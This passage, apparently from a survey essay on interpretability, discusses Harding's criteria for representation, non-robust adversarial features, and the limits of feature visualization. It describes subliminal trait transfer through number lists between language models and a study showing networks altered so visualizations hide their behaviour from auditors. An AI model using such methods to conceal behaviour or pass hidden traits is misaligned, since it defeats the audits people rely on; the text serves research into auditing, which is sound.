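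Harding tests whether a model uses Z by editing its activations. The edit must make every plausible probe for Z less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged, a requirement that Harding calls the control condition. If the output then gets worse as one would expect from losing Z, the model was using Z. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If the edit removes the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50 percent. If the model switched to "was" instead, the edit probably damaged something else.

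The test for misrepresentation checks whether editing a model's activations corrects its error. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, an edit that moves the activations towards "noun" and changes nothing else should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

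Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory, not necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion because it holds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more favorable to the idea of misrepresentation. In its small example network, an internal variable records whether two items match. If the variable records a match when the items differ, it seems natural to call this a misrepresentation, and it may help explain the wrong output.

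### Applying the criteria to adversarial patterns

Harding wrote the tests for activations, but they also work on the two-number classifier s = x₁ + 40x₂ that Ilyas and colleagues' analysis led to. The non-robust feature is x₂. Its sign alone gives the right class 97.7 percent of the time, so x₂ carries information about the class. Replacing x₂ with 0, its average over both classes, leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers accuracy from 98.7 to 84 percent, so the classifier uses x₂.

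x₂ has the wrong sign by chance in about one in 44 ordinary inputs. A positive-class input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.05 gets a score of −1, which is wrong. Restoring x₂ to its class average of 0.1 raises the score to 5. A non-robust feature can therefore meet all three criteria, and it can misrepresent an input without any attacker.

It is harder to say what x₂ represents. If it represents the class, then an attack that reverses x₂ makes the model misrepresent the input. If it represents only the presence of a faint pattern, then the attack has put that pattern into the image and the model has registered it correctly. Harding acknowledges that the criteria provide little guidance on how to determine a representation's content. The dispute over whether an adversarial example is a mistake is partly about what features like x₂ represent.

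An adversarial bug fails the information test because ordinary images hardly vary along its direction, so a probe trained on them would have almost no signal to learn from. Setting the component along that direction to its average would also change almost no predictions on ordinary images. The attacked network does misrepresent the image, since its later activations represent a dog as a plane, but the direction that caused the error represents nothing.

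This verdict depends on the inputs. In a dataset full of attacked images, the bug's direction would predict the attacker's chosen label very well. Harding's task-relative definition has an advantage here because it requires the auditor to state which inputs the claim covers.

Overlapping directions are harder to classify. In the four-class network that stores its classes at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the activations along 135 degrees. If each input contains evidence for only one class, a high reading along 135 degrees means the class is 2 or 3, and a low reading means it is 1 or 4. The direction therefore carries one of the two bits needed to identify the class.

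The network also uses that bit. If we erase the component along 135 degrees, a class 2 input at (0, a) and a class 1 input at (a, 0) both move to (a/2, a/2). The network can then no longer tell class 1 from class 2, or, for the same reason, class 3 from class 4. Because the edit damages the information about every class, it fails the control condition for "class 2". It would pass if we tested it for the odd property "class 2 or 3, as opposed to 1 or 4". Harding's tests therefore show that "class 2" is the wrong name for the direction, but they don't show that the direction is meaningless.

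Class 2's own direction does better. Erasing the whole 90-degree line would also destroy the information about class 4, but removing only the positive values along it doesn't affect class 4 inputs, because the two classes rarely occur together. Harding makes a related point about a common method that erases a property by projecting the activations onto the remaining dimensions. When there are more properties than dimensions, erasing one this way is bound to affect others. Harding accepts that if no edit can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

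### Artifacts that carry information

A pattern can also be an artifact in the sense used for scientific instruments, meaning a systematic by-product of how an instrument interacts with what it measures, rather than a regularity of the thing under study or random noise. When a train passes, the pitch of its horn seems to drop although the horn's note stays the same. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect will draw the wrong conclusion about the horn. Weather radar uses the same effect to measure how fast rain is approaching.

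The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what a network does. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from one level to another, but near the jump the sum overshoots by about 9 percent of the jump's height. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't eliminate it. An observer can reliably locate the jump from the overshoot but would be misled about how high the signal goes.

The four-class network has an artifact of this kind. An input with 0.6 of evidence for class 4 and none for the other classes gives a class 2 readout of −0.6. No input contains a negative amount of evidence for class 2, so this readout is a by-product of how the network stores the classes. It still reliably indicates class 4, and someone who knows how the network arranges its classes can use it to detect class 4.

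Even if non-robust features are artifacts, auditors shouldn't necessarily discount them, because an artifact can meet the tests for information and use. But an auditor who doesn't know an artifact's origin may misidentify what it represents. Researchers have found the origin of at least one artifact. They traced the faint checkerboards in some computer-generated images to the operation that enlarges the image inside the network, and could then reduce them. Most non-robust features have no comparable explanation, although leftover random weights and overlapping directions explain some adversarial sensitivity.

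A researcher can look for artifacts without knowing their origin by applying several different methods to the same data and trusting the patterns that recur. Li and colleagues use a version of this approach when they require a feature to be useful across training methods. The approach can let through an artifact if the methods share a design, and it can miss a real pattern if one of the methods discards it.

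### Fine detail that people cannot see

None of Harding's criteria refers to what people can perceive. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see differences in plumage that people can't, but those differences are still real. Auditors usually check explanations by eye, though, so it helps to know how much predictive content people can't see.

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured this with ordinary photographs and no attacks. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies vary slowly across the picture, and high frequencies make up its fine detail. The researchers kept only the high frequencies of ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested networks on the filtered images. People could barely see anything in these images until the pixel values were rescaled, but the networks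 classified more than 50 percent of them correctly among 1,000 classes. When the researchers instead kept only the lowest frequencies, so that the images looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30 percent.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the finding as a complement to their claim that models will rely on useful features even when people can't make sense of them. The finding is very good evidence that the information exists, but weaker evidence that standard networks use it, because these networks had nothing else to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a network that received only the lowest 15 by 15 of the 32 by 32 frequencies reached 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 96.3 percent for a standard network. A network can evidently classify most images without most of the fine detail, though a standard network may use that detail anyway.

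Non-robust features also differ from high-frequency content. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations against a standard network contain more high-frequency content than natural images do, but are spread across all frequencies. The network was sensitive to added noise at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest. This explains why removing fine detail, as JPEG compression does, fails as a defence. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies.

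### Do the perturbations affect people?

If people respond to adversarial perturbations even slightly, and in the attacker's chosen direction, the perturbations must contain something that means the same thing to people and networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

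A perturbation might cause errors just by making the picture worse. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. Flipping preserves a perturbation's size and texture, but the flipped perturbations changed their test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 percent of images. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance for all three pairs.

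These perturbations changed pixel values by 32 levels out of 255, four times the usual limit of 8, and sometimes visibly altered edges and textures. They generally did not fool people who had unlimited time.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, dealt with both limitations. Their first experiment probably uses the same data as the 2018 study, since the number of participants matches for every pair of classes, so it should not count as a replication. But it does show how large the effect was. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones.

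The next three experiments were new, with 389 to 396 participants each and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. The perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 levels.

| Perturbation towards the named class, compared with | Bias towards the attacker's choice (95% confidence interval) |
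|---|---|
| A perturbation away from that class | 3 to 5 points |
| The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| A perturbation towards a different class | 5 to 7 points |

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for every class tested. People sided with the network only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But image quality can't explain the preference, because a mirrored perturbation has the same size and statistics as the original.

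Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported much higher agreement, but for a different task and different images. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 synthetic pictures that AlexNet had confidently labelled as objects. For each picture, they guessed which of two labels AlexNet had chosen, the other being random, and they were right 74 percent of the time. When the options were AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob, agreement was above chance for 71 percent of the images. For a set of eight pictures that looked like television static, agreement was above chance on every one.

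Zhou and Firestone also showed people 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered, and asked which wrong digit the network had seen. 89 percent of participants did better than chance. That figure includes anyone who beat chance even slightly, so it isn't an accuracy rate. The attack had also changed up to 14 percent of the pixels, often making strokes visibly appear or vanish.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes these findings, describing the agreement as weak and highly variable. It attributes what remains to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, an orange blob fits "bagel" better than it fits most random labels. When the experimenters controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and the type of attack, agreement dropped to near chance. This criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments,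 where both pictures came from the same photograph and differed only in a faint perturbation.

The evidence supports the modest claim that some perturbations contain patterns that affect people as well as networks, so "invisible" is a matter of degree and viewing conditions. We can learn little from it about adversarial bugs, because Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks together, which filters out anything specific to one of them. In an informal comparison on one photograph of a cat, the altered cat looked less like a dog when they attacked fewer networks.

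Non-robust features also create a practical problem for Harding's tests. A common way to change one property is to swap in activations from a second input that differs only in that property. Two photographs that seem to differ only in whether the animal is furry may also differ in non-robust features, in which case the swap changes those too. Harding expects that researchers will need to control for some "alien" properties, which have no obvious match among human concepts.

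### Text that looks like noise

Language models offer a partial parallel. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a search procedure to turn ordinary instructions into strings that look garbled to people but are meant to be equivalent for a model. It then trained three models on a garbled version of the instructions in LIMA, a small, high-quality set of instruction-following examples. In a head-to-head test against the same models trained on the original LIMA, the models trained on garbled instructions won 49.8, 47.1 and 52.2 percent of the time, so the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

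This loosely resembles networks learning from relabelled images. However, the training answers were still in ordinary language, and a model can learn much about how to answer from the answers alone. Equal win rates are evidence that the garbled instructions have usable content only to the extent that training on truly meaningless instructions does worse. The garbled instructions also had no visible message pointing to a wrong answer, unlike the fixed-label dataset.

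The proposed explanation for the effect is that the models filter out irrelevant tokens (the word fragments they process) and infer the meaning from the relevant ones. This makes the strings less mysterious, since a patient reader might be able to do some of the same. Such strings hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so they are not useful features in the sense of predicting something across ordinary data. They do show that a model can extract information from input that looks like noise.

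### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data look unrelated to what the model learns. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train another copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never sees the instruction about the animal, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's.

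Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction,

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their rank and α sets the size of the correction. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, rank 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Students picked up a preference for cats best at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64, and less well at lower or higher ranks. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

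Context matters as much. Qwen, the model mainly used in the experiments, normally starts with a system prompt that states its name. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. A student trained at rank 32 with that prompt mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers with the prompt present and 12.9 percent with it empty. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it everywhere except that word produced very little.

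This supports one part of the image findings, that data can carry a trace people don't notice but a second model can learn. It doesn't support the claim that the trace reflects a regularity in the world, since lists of numbers don't predict anything about wolves in ordinary text. In Wallace's experiment, the closest one with images, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from pictures of clothes that a digit classifier had labelled.

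One proposed mechanism does resemble interference. According to Nief and colleagues, Zur and colleagues hypothesize that making a model more likely to output "owl" also makes it more likely to output an unrelated number such as "087", because the model computes many token scores from far fewer activations. Training the model on the number would then make it more likely to output "owl".

Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon a fragile artifact. Their evidence comes from openly available models, whereas Cloud and colleagues found the effect more consistently in OpenAI's models, whose training method is not public. Even if the effect is always a fragile artifact, a student that has acquired the preference for wolves does name them more often. An auditor would need to report that student's preference, but would be wrong to conclude that the numbers are about wolves.

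### Which criteria each position accepts

Ilyas and colleagues require that a feature carry information and that the model use it. They define a feature as useful if it carries information about the label in the data. Engstrom and colleagues also distinguish a model's sensitivity to a pattern from its reliance on it, which is close to what Harding's use criterion requires. They grant that a predictive pattern may exist in the data without every model learning it. Visibility is not a criterion in their account.

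Nakkiran, and Crawford and colleagues, can accept the same criteria, but they disagree about how many adversarial examples meet them. Crawford and colleagues' ensemble score indirectly tests for information.

Li and colleagues also require that a pattern stay informative when the training method changes, a condition that Harding's criteria don't impose. Most non-robust features fail this requirement.

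Gorton and Lewis, and Stevinson and colleagues, hold that the underlying features carry information and that the network uses them. Their account bears mostly on Harding's control condition, because a direction that mixes several features can't be edited as if it were a single feature. Harding's misrepresentation criterion has received the least attention. Most adversarial experiments create errors, but to test this criterion, researchers would take an ordinary photograph that the model already gets wrong, correct a single non-robust feature, and check whether the model then gets it right.

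## Feature visualizations as evidence

To test whether a unit represents some property, an auditor first needs a guess at what the property is. Feature visualization is a popular source of guesses because it produces a picture that strongly activates the unit. On a standard model, though, the raw picture is unreadable, and researchers have to constrain it heavily before it shows anything a person could name. These constraints can remove patterns the model responds to and add patterns it ignores.

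### From noise to a picture

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sets out the procedure that most later work builds on. The auditor chooses a target, which can be a single neuron, a channel (neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image) or a class logit. The auditor then starts with an image of random noise and uses gradient ascent to change it in ways that raise the target's activation. Most of the images in the article took 2,560 steps.

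Olah and colleagues got better pictures of a class by optimizing its logit than by optimizing its probability. If a model has only two classes and both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 50 percent. Lowering the second logit to −1 raises the first class's probability to 95 percent without adding any evidence for that class.

Researchers synthesize images that activate a unit to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it, although searching a dataset for photographs would be simpler. Photographs that activate a dog-face unit may also contain collars and grass, but an optimized image needs to contain only what raises the activation.

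Plain gradient ascent on a standard model produces fine noise and repetitive patterns, which Olah and colleagues consider closely related to adversarial examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar artifacts when the target is a concept vector, a direction that researchers fit to examples of a concept such as "car" or "horse".

The two-number classifier s = x₁ + 40x₂ illustrates one reason for this. Its gradient is (1, 40), so a step of length 1 along it from the origin adds 0.025 to x₁ and almost 1 to x₂. In the positive class, x₂ averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a value of 1 is 18 standard deviations above average. The resulting "image" consists almost entirely of a real, useful feature, at a strength that no ordinary input has.

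Olah and colleagues group the remedies into three types. One type, frequency penalties, reduces sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, either by penalizing them directly or by blurring the image at every step. This suppresses noise but also weakens real edges.

Random transformations shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. If a pattern has alternating light and dark columns, each one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps light and dark, so the pattern's effect on the unit averages out over many random shifts. The same shift would hardly change columns 100 pixels wide. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5 percent.

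Learned priors restrict the search to images that are plausible under a second network trained on photographs. They give the most realistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the model being studied and which came from the prior.

These methods are still in use, often in combination. *SALVE* (2025) uses pixel penalties and random transformations to visualize the directions of a sparse autoencoder. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO, which represents the image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave and adjusts only its phase, or position. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends visualization to diffusion models. It starts the ascent from an image made by steering the model with the feature being visualized, so the feature may be visible before the ascent begins.

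Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that even a simple penalty acts as a prior. If R(x) is the penalty and λ its weight, then the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp( s(x) ) · exp( −λR(x) ).

The second factor is a claim about what images look like, and the auditor has made it before looking at the model.

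### Legible or faithful

If a standard model relies on non-robust features, a constraint that removes invisible patterns also removes some of what the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless the model is trained differently.

In the two-number example, a penalty strong enough to hold x₂ near zero leaves a picture that shows only x₁. The classifier does use x₁, but the picture would omit x₂, the more useful feature.

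Olah and colleagues, by contrast, describe noisy images as "kind of cheating", because they activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. Part of the noise seems to come from the network's design. Layers that skip pixels or pool neighbouring ones leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, so some pixels get larger updates for reasons unrelated to any object. On this view, an auditor who wants to know how the model works on real inputs has to remove the noise. Olah and colleagues add that if the optimization runs long enough, some of what the neuron genuinely detects tends to appear too, though the noise still dominates.

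A feature visualization would look noisy whether the non-robust feature is a real model concept or an artifact, so the noise isn't evidence for either view. As with any adversarial direction, the test is whether ordinary photographs vary along the pattern and whether that variation predicts the correct label.

The answer can also be mixed. In the two-number example, x₂ easily passes this test even though no input with x₂ = 1 ever occurs. The fixed-label experiment suggests that some gradient-made patterns in real classifiers would pass too. But that experiment made very small changes to real photographs, while ascent from noise changes its input much more, so the result doesn't apply to every speckle in a visualization.

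### Robust models need no image prior

The dilemma would ease if the model did not rely on features people can't see. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), using standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They optimised images to maximise single activations in the penultimate layer, starting from noise or random photographs, with no penalties, transformations or other image prior.

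On the standard networks, the ascent found inputs with large activations, but these inputs looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. On the robust networks, it produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes. Maximising a given activation produced the same concept from different starting images. The concept also appeared in the test photographs where that activation was highest, which links the synthetic images to ordinary inputs.

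Engstrom and colleagues also tried to alter one photograph so that its penultimate-layer activations matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. They could get close on a standard network while barely changing the first photograph, but a robust network required changes much larger than those used in training. Images with similar activations in the robust network therefore tend to look alike, which is what an auditor assumes when reading a visualization by eye.

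Adversarial training is itself a prior, as Engstrom and colleagues say, because it pushes the network to ignore small changes that people also ignore. This prior acts on the model's weights, so the picture shows what the trained model responds to without a prior added during visualization. The picture is good evidence about that robust model but gives an auditor little evidence about a standard model that someone else has deployed. The standard model may have non-robust features that a legible picture from its robust counterpart would not show.

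### What people learn from the pictures

A visualization that explains a unit should help people predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using channels throughout InceptionV1, the ImageNet classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied. Participants saw reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs that strongly activated the channel.

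The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Photographs had the same advantage in a second experiment with 23 people, and experts did no better than lay participants. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a photograph.

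Synthetic images clearly carry information about the unit, but less than a simple dataset search provides. The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the new images were also photographs and a participant could succeed by matching the grass and ignoring the dog. Synthetic images are supposed to isolate what causes the unit to activate, but doing so gave no advantage in this task.

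Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which feature visualization should help. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the unit more. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and, as experts, two of the researchers.

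| Reference images | Correct answers by crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66 to 67% |

The synthetic images gave no measurable advantage over the alternatives, even in a task about causes. People who saw no reference images still did better than chance, perhaps because covering the main object is usually a good guess.

Borowski and colleagues ask whether the features a network is sensitive to might be imperceptible. Their 92 percent result limits how far that can be true, since it means visible content usually separates the photographs a channel responds to most from those it responds to least. It doesn't show that the visible content causes the response. If a channel responded to a faint texture that occurs only on dogs, people could still answer correctly by looking for dogs. The patch experiment doesn't establish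 the cause either, because covering a dog's head hides both the faint and the visible patterns on it.

### Pictures detached from behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. They altered InceptionV1 so that the visualizations of its class units showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a second method, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

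Both manipulations work because synthetic images are very different from photographs. A small classifier could distinguish them with 99.5 percent accuracy, and the synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. A network can therefore behave one way on synthetic images and another way on everything else. Geirhos and colleagues describe a company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator. Their scenario assumes the auditor's method stays fixed, so varying the settings and starting images might expose some manipulations.

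Most models that auditors examine probably contain no such trick. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem by comparing the activations that visualizations and photographs produce at each layer of an unaltered InceptionV1. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class typically score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. If the network processes a visualization of "cat" like a photograph of a cat, the visualization should score near 1.

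Through about the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored roughly 0. In those layers, a picture synthesized for "cat" was no more similar to cat photographs than pictures of aeroplanes or pizzas were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is unsurprising, because a picture that isolates the cause of a response lacks the background and incidental detail of a real photograph. But the missing detail does not easily explain a score near zero in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The network seems to process the two kinds of image differently along much of the route from pixels to the "cat" unit.

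Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of feature visualization can guarantee a correct reading of a unit. A perfect visualization shows the inputs at which a unit's activation is highest and lowest. For example, two units might respond to a single number between 0 and 1, both with their lowest activation at 0 and their highest at 1. One stays near its minimum until the input reaches 0.9, and the other is already near its maximum at 0.1. Their visualizations are identical, but at 0.5 the first is near its minimum and the second is near its maximum. An observer who knows only the extremes can't guarantee a more accurate prediction of a unit's activation than the midpoint between its lowest and highest values.

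The proof covers neural networks in general. One exception is the easier task of telling whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, when the function has a known and sufficiently low limit on how fast it changes. Adversarial training pushes networks toward a lower limit, which may partly explain why their visualizations are easier to trust.

The lack of a guarantee is a less serious problem than a misleading visualization. The proof allows arbitrarily contrived functions, and people answered 82 percent of Borowski's questions correctly. The result mostly counts against treating a visualization as conclusive evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and they advise against relying on it when a third party audits a model it didn't train. Looking at real photographs as well is sensible, but they note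 that others have found ways to manipulate those too.

### Matching the activations of real photographs

If the problem is that the optimizer leaves the range of natural inputs, one solution is to stop maximising activations. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have the same distribution as those of 50 real reference images. The references are random photographs of the class when visualizing a class, and the image patches that activate the neuron most when visualizing an inner neuron.

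VITAL compares activations by rank. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the average reference has the values 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 when sorted. A synthetic image with values 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 matches well, because each value is within 0.1 of the reference value of the same rank. The mean squared difference is 0.01, wherever in the image the values occur. An image that repeats the same motif everywhere might have values 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a mean squared difference of 0.315. The loss therefore penalises the repetition common in other visualizations.

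The table compares VITAL with MACO and with an older method that optimizes the image in Fourier space, all on a ResNet-50. The test measures how well CLIP, which was not used to make the images, identifies the class from each image.

| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
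| Photographs | – | 69.1% |

In a user study, 58 participants also gave VITAL's images higher ratings and described them more accurately. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL can fail on complicated scenes and fine structure. In one example, it produced a distorted Persian cat.

These scores are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. VITAL's picture for "tiger" looks like a tiger because it was optimized to match the network's activations on photographs labeled "tiger". If the classifier's tiger logit depended mainly on a faint pattern in those photographs, VITAL would probably still produce a picture of a tiger. The picture shows what the network represents when given tiger photographs, and much of that may not affect the classifier's decision.

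To deal with this, VITAL can weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target. It uses these weights for inner neurons, where grass in the background of bird photographs might otherwise end up in the visualization of a beak detector. Görgün and colleagues also tried the weights on classes. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the weighted picture kept the cap and the colour of the spores and lost the rest. They describe the choice as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and they left the weights out when making their main class images.

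### Reweighting natural images

Zhou and colleagues replace the single best picture with a distribution of pictures. They start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and look for a new distribution q(x) in which a unit's average activation s(x) reaches a chosen level. Of all the distributions that reach it, they want the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solution is

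q(x) = p(x) · exp( βs(x) ) / Z,

where β sets the strength of the reweighting and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on 90 percent of natural images, 1 on 9 percent and 2 on 1 percent. With β = 2, the shares become about 43, 32 and 26 percent, so strongly activating images are common but milder ones remain. A search for the top few photographs would show only images with an activation of 2, and plain ascent might produce an image outside all three groups.

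Reweighting the two-number classifier's ordinary data by exp(βs) with β = 0.2 moves the average input from (0, 0) to about (0.96, 0.096). Both features keep the proportions they have in real data, whereas plain ascent moved x₂ forty times as far as x₁ and a strong penalty removed x₂. In that sense, reweighting recovers exactly what the classifier uses. However, x₂ changes only a tenth as much as x₁, so a person looking at the result would still see mainly x₁ and could miss the non-robust feature, even though the image is faithful.

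Nobody knows p(x) for photographs, so Zhou and colleagues approximated it with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, they also pushed the image along the gradient of the unit's activation. They applied this method to 100 sparse-dictionary features (similar to sparse autoencoder features) in the recent vision model DINOv3. They tuned it, MACO, and DiffExplainer, which optimizes the text prompt of an image generator, to reach similar activations. They then compared the results.

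Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. All six gave the new method the highest average, but the people disagreed about the size of its lead over MACO. One person's averages were 2.90 for the new method and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. The raters could judge whether a concept was visible, but not whether the feature responded to it.

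Equal activations don't settle that either. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues also used CLIP to push the images towards a fixed text description. The feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, while the content of the images changed greatly. Very different scenes can evidently activate the feature about equally, so the prior and the text strongly influence which one appears. Pushing the images along the gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, so part of the activation could come from a faint pattern while the diffusion model supplies the recognisable scene around it.

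The choice of prior affected the results more obviously. When Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on faces, an automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that looks unnatural but affects the model's output. A diffusion model may also fail to reproduce faint patterns, since diffusion-trained networks preserved non-robust features poorly in Li and colleagues' tests.

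The ratings also depend on what an auditor visualizes. With the same sampler, an AI rater gave the dictionary features an average of 2.90 and individual neurons 2.24. This fits the idea that single neurons mix several features, though the ratings again only measure how readable the pictures are.

### Which claims a picture supports

Suppose a visualization of a unit clearly shows dog fur. The auditor can conclude that at least one input containing fur activates the unit strongly, and that "responds to fur" is a hypothesis worth testing. The hypothesis gains support if fur appears from different starting images and under different constraints, and most of all if the model is robust and the visualization needed no image prior. To claim that the unit detects fur, the auditor still has to show that ordinary photographs with fur activate it more than similar ones without. Even that would not show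 that the unit responds *only* to fur, because the constraints would have hidden any imperceptible pattern that also activates it.

A visualization that looks like noise shows that the unit is sensitive to fine patterns, which is useful to know if security is the concern. It doesn't show that the unit is meaningless, since units that give noise under plain gradient ascent can give readable pictures when the optimization is constrained, and people can often predict how these units respond to photographs. The noise also doesn't show that the model uses the pattern on ordinary inputs. The auditor would have to test that on photographs.

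Feature visualizations are weakest as evidence that a feature is absent. Gradient ascent usually finds one peak, and a unit can have several, so visualizing every unit in a layer and seeing no trace of a forbidden feature doesn't show that the layer lacks it. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that appeared, from a single picture, to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several pictures and optimized them to differ, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

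A visualization can also miss a feature because a penalty suppressed it, the learned prior can't produce it, or a developer hid it. Researchers can measure how often a visualization method misses features by testing it on models with planted ones. Without that measurement for the method and kind of model in question, a missing pattern shows only that this search did not find it under these constraints.

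## Counterfactual images made by gradient ascent

An auditor can explain a single decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, quote the standard example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. For a photograph and a standard classifier, the same method returns the photograph with a little noise added.

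### One search with two names

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes both searches as one problem. Given an input x and a desired output t, find the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′( f(x′), t ),

where d measures how far the input has moved, d′ measures how far the output still is from t, and λ sets the balance between them. A small d keeps an explanation short and an attack hard to notice.

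If the model's score is linear, f(x) = w · x + b, the smallest Euclidean change that brings the score to a target s is

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖².

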